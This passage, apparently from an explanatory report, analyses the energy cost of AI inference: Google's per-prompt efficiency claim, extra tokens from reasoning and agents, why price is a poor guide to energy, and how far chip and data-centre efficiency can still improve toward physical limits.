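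Google attributes the saving partly to mixtures of experts, more efficient chips and larger batches. It also trained smaller models to imitate its larger ones and used the smaller ones to answer queries. Another technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass instead of writing them one by one.

But the size of the reduction probably reflects Google's starting point more than the usual pace of progress. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours means that the median prompt used about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024. That is 25 times the Microsoft estimate for a query to a large model on H100s, which Nvidia was selling by then. Google seems to have served Gemini very inefficiently at first, perhaps because it used large models or because many machines stood idle, and it could fix such a problem only once.

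A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Suppose that 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each, and users replace ten of them with research tasks that use 10 watt-hours each. The median stays at 0.24, but the mean rises to about 1.2, five times as much. The mix of prompts may also have shifted towards simpler questions. The 33-fold figure compares typical prompts from two different years, which may not be equally difficult.

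Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the claim, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. The factor is still 33, so it appears to describe the same twelve months rather than a further improvement. Google's total electricity use rose 37% in the year the report covers, Axios reports.

### Cheaper tokens, costlier tasks

In the Microsoft simulation, a 5,000-token answer uses less energy per token than a 300-token answer (about 2.8 joules against 3.7), but 13 times as much energy in total. The lower energy per token is partly an artefact of Oviedo and colleagues' assumption that a server keeps the same speed after 4,000 tokens, whereas real servers slow down as the text grows. In the version published in the journal *Joule*, Oviedo and colleagues add that servers can handle fewer long queries at once, which also raises the energy each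 one uses.

Three changes have increased the number of tokens per task. Models now reason at length before answering. Some services run the model several times on the same problem and keep the best result. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, calls the model again after each one, and every call must include the record of the work so far, including files the agent has opened and the output of programs it has run.

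The table shows the effect with invented numbers. At first, writing a token takes 3.5 joules and reading one takes a tenth of that. Later, both take a fifth as much energy as before. The agent makes 30 calls and writes 1,000 tokens in each. It starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each call adds the 1,000 tokens it wrote and 1,000 tokens of tool results.

| Invented example | Tokens read | Tokens written | Energy at first | Energy later |
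|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 500 | 300 | 0.34 Wh | 0.07 Wh |
| Answer after long reasoning | 500 | 5,000 | 4.9 Wh | 1.0 Wh |
| Four reasoned attempts | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20 Wh | 3.9 Wh |
| Agent that rereads everything at each call | 1,020,000 | 30,000 | 128 Wh | 26 Wh |
| Agent that reuses earlier calculations | 34,000 | 30,000 | 32 Wh | 6.5 Wh |

The energy needed for each task falls to a fifth, but a user who moves from direct answers to long reasoning over the same period uses almost three times as much energy per question. A user who moves to the more efficient agent uses 19 times as much. Rereading takes a lot of energy because the record grows with each step, so the agent processes over a million tokens in total, although the record never exceeds 63,000. Providers avoid most of this repeated processing by storing the intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed.

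The user can also keep the energy per answer constant. With the original 0.34 watt-hours, the model could later write about 1,700 tokens instead of 300. If the extra reasoning improves the answer, performance has risen without more energy or a larger model. The gain depends on the question, since more reasoning helps with a proof but hardly at all with naming the capital of France.

Comparisons between models often mix the effect of answer length with the effect of model size. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured 3,590 joules per prompt for a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters and 98.6 joules for an ordinary model with 0.5 billion, and attributed the 36-fold difference to reasoning. But the reasoning model generated only about 3.8 times as many tokens, roughly 1,970 against 515. The remaining factor of 9.5 comes from higher energy use per token, as expected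 for a model with eight times the parameters.

### How much long reasoning a constant supply allows

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that serving a billion ordinary queries a day takes 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.73 watt-hours each. The average is more than twice the median because the longest answers raise it and because the researchers add 31% for the rest of the service. If a tenth of the queries involve long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, with the long queries averaging about 10 watt-hours each and using about 60% of the energy.

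Garland and Heneghan reach a similar result for universities, where the most demanding 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. Their model takes several assumptions from the Microsoft study, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both results also come from simulations, though ML.ENERGY's measurements support the claim that a single long answer uses a lot of energy.

Efficiency gains could offset a large shift towards long reasoning. Oviedo and colleagues expect measures that companies already use or could soon adopt to cut the energy per query 8- to 20-fold. The eightfold cut combines factors of about 1.5 from hardware, 2 from the way companies serve queries and 2.5 from better models. With an eightfold saving on every query, about half of the billion daily queries could involve long reasoning without raising energy use above the original 0.73 gigawatt-hours, and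 all of them could with a 20-fold saving.

This calculation holds the number of queries and the length of the reasoning constant. It also counts each call to a model as one query, so a task that takes an agent 30 calls counts as 30 of the billion. Oviedo and colleagues warn that if each query uses less energy, people may make more queries and accept longer answers.

### Harder tasks and the energy of success

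Results from agents give some evidence for the other half of the 2021 pattern, in which the best performance needs much more energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant that can use tools. On the eight-H100 server, Qwen3-30B completed 8.6% of the tasks using 1.0 kilojoule per attempt, while MiniMax-M2.5 completed 16.4% using 7.3 kilojoules per attempt.

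An agent that tried such tasks until one succeeded would need, on average, the energy per attempt divided by the success rate. That is about 12 kilojoules per success for Qwen3-30B and 45 for MiniMax-M2.5, so the model with twice the success rate would use about four times as much energy per completed task. Repeated attempts only help with tasks that the weaker model can sometimes complete, and only if someone can tell when it has succeeded.

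This pattern has exceptions. On 80 tasks in a computer terminal, MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest success rate of three models, 39.7%, and used the least energy. GPT-OSS-120B completed 30.4% and used a third more energy per attempt. The success rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but a better model can evidently save energy, perhaps because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

These results don't show how much more energy an agent needs than a chatbot. The server spent less than five seconds on each task on average, which is very short for multi-step work. MiniMax-M2.5 also used less energy per terminal task (2.3 kilojoules) than Qwen3-8B used to answer one ordinary question by itself on a B200 (6.4 kilojoules). The tests probably divided the machines' time among tasks differently, so only comparisons within the same set are safe.

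A company can use less energy per question by keeping large models for the questions that need them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, 81% of which small models could handle. Sending each question to the right model would use 80% less energy than sending all of them to Qwen3-235B. If the routing software chose correctly only 80% of the time and sent the other questions to the large model, the saving would still be 64%. The simulation assumes the large model answers 16 questions at a time. With larger batches, it would use less energy per question, and the saving would shrink.

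### Why price is a poor guide to energy

Prices are much easier to find than energy measurements, and they have fallen fast. Lower energy use can reduce prices, but so can cheaper chips, busier servers, smaller profit margins or a decision to sell at a loss.

Even at a single moment, differences in price don't match differences in energy use. In August 2025, according to the price list that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-120B cost over four times as much per token as GPT-OSS-20B. On a B200, they measured only about a sixth more energy per question for the larger model, at least when it answered one question at a time. The same list gives the price of Qwen3-4B as zero, though running it takes electricity.

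Price per task is more informative than price per token because it rises when a model reasons at greater length, an effect that a falling price per token would hide. At Qwen3-235B's listed price of $0.88 per million tokens written, a 300-token answer costs about $0.0003 and a 5,000-token answer costs $0.0044. However, price per task doesn't measure electricity.

Electricity is too small a part of an answer's price for price and energy use to move together. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 0.31 watt-hours of a typical query cost about $0.00003. Qwen3-235B's listed price for reading 500 tokens and writing 300 is about $0.00037, so electricity would account for roughly 8% of it. The provider could halve the price without using any less electricity, while halving its electricity use might lower the price by only 4%.

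## How far chips can still cut the energy of a calculation

The claim that AI performance can keep rising at constant energy use depends partly on hardware. If the number of operations chips do per joule keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 each year, it will be about 14 times higher after ten years. Engineers can repeat only some of the improvements behind this growth.

### The rate of improvement

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Koomey's law, the observation that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000. Since then they have doubled about every 2.7 years, so yearly improvement has slowed from a factor of 1.6 to 1.3.

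Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the energy efficiency of leading AI chips a gain of roughly 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.7 years. These figures don't match, because a 40% annual gain doubles efficiency in about two years, while a doubling every 2.7 years is a gain of 29% a year. The 40% may be left over from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which pairs it with a doubling every two years. The lower rate fits Nvidia's recent chips better. The B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, a gain of about 30% a year. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years, a gain of 26% a year.

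Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found a similar rate for whole machines. They fitted trends to 57 supercomputers that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they started up between 2019 and 2025. Operations per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and other overheads, grew by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43).

The paper's other trends imply a slower gain in efficiency. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and power by a factor of 2.0, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.25. Rounding could explain the difference, since the paper also says that power doubled every 13 months, or by a factor of 1.9 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency therefore accounts for at most about a third of the growth in performance, and extra electricity for the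 rest.

The supercomputer data support the chip trend less than they appear to. For 85% of the systems, Pilz and colleagues estimated power from the chips' rated maximum, multiplied by a fixed 2.03 for the other hardware and by an assumed data-centre overhead, so their result largely repeats the trend in chip ratings. Efficiency improved more slowly between the fastest machines of 2019 and 2025. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019, but needed 300 megawatts instead of 13. Efficiency therefore slightly more than doubled in six years, a gain of about 15% a year. But two machines are too few to establish a trend, and their power figures may not cover the same equipment.

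### Which gains engineers can repeat

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch. Chip makers have repeated this gain with each generation, but doing so is getting harder. In what the industry calls the 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and Ho and colleagues cite a roadmap in which this distance shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. The wires between transistors have improved less. At a given voltage, charging a centimetre of wire takes about as much energy as it did in 2007, and wires now probably use more energy than the transistors they connect.

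Specialised matrix units such as tensor cores save energy by letting many multiplications share the same control circuits. According to Epoch AI, the raw speed of GPUs grew about 20% a year, and tensor cores and lower-precision numbers added further gains. These figures measure speed, so they don't show how much each change improved energy efficiency.

Chips still contain some waste that designers could remove. Ho and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. If a third of them serve this work, that is still about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs. Designers could eliminate part of this excess by building chips that do fewer kinds of work, but this would be a one-time gain.

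The savings from lower precision are even closer to running out. A number with fewer bits needs a smaller multiplier, and the chip has less data to move. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 1-bit number only two.

The efficiency trend for supercomputers is based on 16-bit operations, so it leaves out any gain from moving to 8 or 4 bits. A company that moved from 16 to 4 bits over ten years might perform four times as many operations with the same power, a gain of about 1.15 times a year. Combined with the general trend, this would increase its operations per joule about 1.5 times a year for that decade, after which growth would return to the general trend of 1.3 times a year. The extra operations help only if the model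 works about as well at lower precision.

Moving data often takes much more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues list typical costs in femtojoules, or millionths of a billionth of a joule:

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 femtojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 femtojoules |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 femtojoules |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 femtojoules |

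Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much as one operation on it. Larger batches spread this energy over more operations, and designers can reduce it by putting more memory on the chip or closer to it. But at its rated efficiency, an H100 already uses only about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation. If the arithmetic takes 150 of these, eliminating all other energy use would improve efficiency less than fivefold.

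Better utilisation has a lower ceiling. Pilz and colleagues assume that the largest training runs use 40% of their chips' peak speed, so perfect software could make them at most 2.5 times as fast.

### Rated and delivered efficiency

Chips deliver less than their rated efficiency because waiting for data reduces their speed more than their power use. Other equipment also uses electricity. For a data centre running Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load, Epoch AI estimates that the rest of each server adds 53% to the power of the GPUs. Networking and management machines add 14% to that total, and cooling and power losses add 40% to the resulting total. The data centre therefore uses 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, or 2.44, times the power of its GPUs, which get about 40% of the electricity.

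Suppose a chip is rated at 2 trillion operations per joule. Dividing by 2.44 gives 0.82 trillion for the data centre as a whole. If the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed while drawing full power, the figure falls to 0.33 trillion. If it runs at that speed but draws two thirds of its maximum power on average, the figure is about 0.5 trillion, a quarter of the rating.

The gap between rated and delivered efficiency affects the trend only if it changes, which it can. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so newer chips seem to have improved more at inference than their peak speeds suggest. However, these figures are for total capacity and don't show how much capacity per joule has changed. Mytton, in *AI data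 center energy in 2026*, points out that agents also depend on ordinary processors, storage and networks. More efficient AI chips don't reduce the energy this equipment uses.

Newer chips also draw more power each. In the supercomputer data, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year while power doubled, so power per chip rose about 25% a year. Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy* cites researcher Dan Alistarh as saying that energy bills have roughly doubled when users upgraded to newer Nvidia chips. A company with a fixed electricity supply therefore has to replace its chips with fewer new ones and rely on each doing more.

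Measurements would show how fast energy efficiency is improving in practice. *MLPerf Power* (2024) calls for a standard energy-efficiency benchmark that covers everything from small devices to large clusters, because machine learning runs on hardware with very different patterns of power use.

### Little left to save in the building

Reducing data-centre overhead offers little further gain. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the PUE of AI data centres fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. They subtracted 0.29 from the average for all American data centres, because that was the gap between specialised AI sites and the average in 2023. Reducing PUE from 1.10 to the minimum of 1 would allow 10% more computation with the same electricity, about as much as four months of progress in chips.

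The 1.4 in Epoch AI's calculation describes a data centre at maximum load. That figure matters to a company whose grid connection limits its peak power. Lowering it from 1.4 to 1.1 would equal about 11 months of progress in chips, but this gain, too, could be made only once.

### The physical limits

Ho and colleagues also estimated how far CMOS, the type of digital circuit in nearly all processors, can improve. The basic physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The paper gives 4 × 10⁻²¹ because it leaves out the factor ln 2, but this hardly affects the result.

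An H100 uses about 250 million times that energy for one 16-bit operation. Most of this gap will remain, because each operation involves many switches and a chip must store bits with far more energy than the minimum to keep them reliable. Ho and colleagues therefore built their estimate from the energy of transistors and wires:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

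Capacitance is how much charge a wire takes up per volt. The estimate for the number of switches starts from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. About a tenth of these switch at a time, which gives 30 switches per operation. With control circuits and less favourable assumptions, the number could be as high as 3,000.

Voltage has a large effect because the formula squares it. Current chips run at about 0.7 volts. Lowering the voltage saves energy until the extra loss from leakage current outweighs the saving. Ho and colleagues cite one study that found the best value to be around 0.2 volts and another that put the practical minimum at 0.5. They allowed for anything from 0.1 to 0.6.

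With middle values for every quantity, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues then drew many random combinations of values from each quantity's range and got an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's rated efficiency.

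The estimated headroom is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), which gives a range from about 41 to 1,040 times. If voltage can't fall below 0.6 volts, the headroom is about 115 times, using the middle values for everything else. If quartering the number of bits cut the energy of an operation to a quarter instead of a sixteenth, as the rough rule for speed suggests, the headroom would be about 840 times.

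### How long the headroom would last

If chips can still improve by a factor of H and they improve by a factor of g each year, they reach the limit after ln H ÷ ln g years. The table uses the middle estimate and one standard deviation on each side.

| Yearly gain | Gain in ten years | Years to use up 41 times | Years to use up 207 times | Years to use up 1,040 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6 times | 20 | 29 | 38 |
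| 1.3 times | 14 times | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 1.4 times | 29 times | 11 | 16 | 21 |

These years count from the H100's release in 2022. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, chips would reach the middle estimate around 2042. Because this growth is exponential, 25 times as much headroom would add only about 12 years. Faster growth would help a company with a fixed energy supply sooner, but it would also leave less headroom for later years.

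Some companies promise faster progress. AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, aims to make whole racks of equipment 20 times as efficient by 2030, according to Quartz. Even spread over six years, that would be a gain of about 1.65 times a year. This is only a target, and because it covers whole racks, it could include one-time savings from data movement.

Efficiency gains will also probably slow before chips reach the limit, possibly long before, because there is little room left to lower numerical precision and transistors are shrinking more slowly. If efficiency grew by 30% a year for ten years and by 15% a year for the next ten, the second decade would bring a fourfold gain instead of a 14-fold one.

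A company gets these gains only as it replaces its chips. Most AI chips are now fairly new, because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With a constant electricity supply, the average chip would be older. If a company devoted a fifth of its power to new chips each year and retired the oldest, its whole stock would be a little over half as efficient as the newest chips. The stock's efficiency would still grow 1.3-fold a year, but from a lower level.

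The limit also applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue and optical computing, designs that calculate inside the memory, and reversible logic, which would recover much of the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of releasing it as heat. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could in principle use less energy than the bound implies for today's designs. Engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially, and Ho and colleagues did not assess whether that is feasible.
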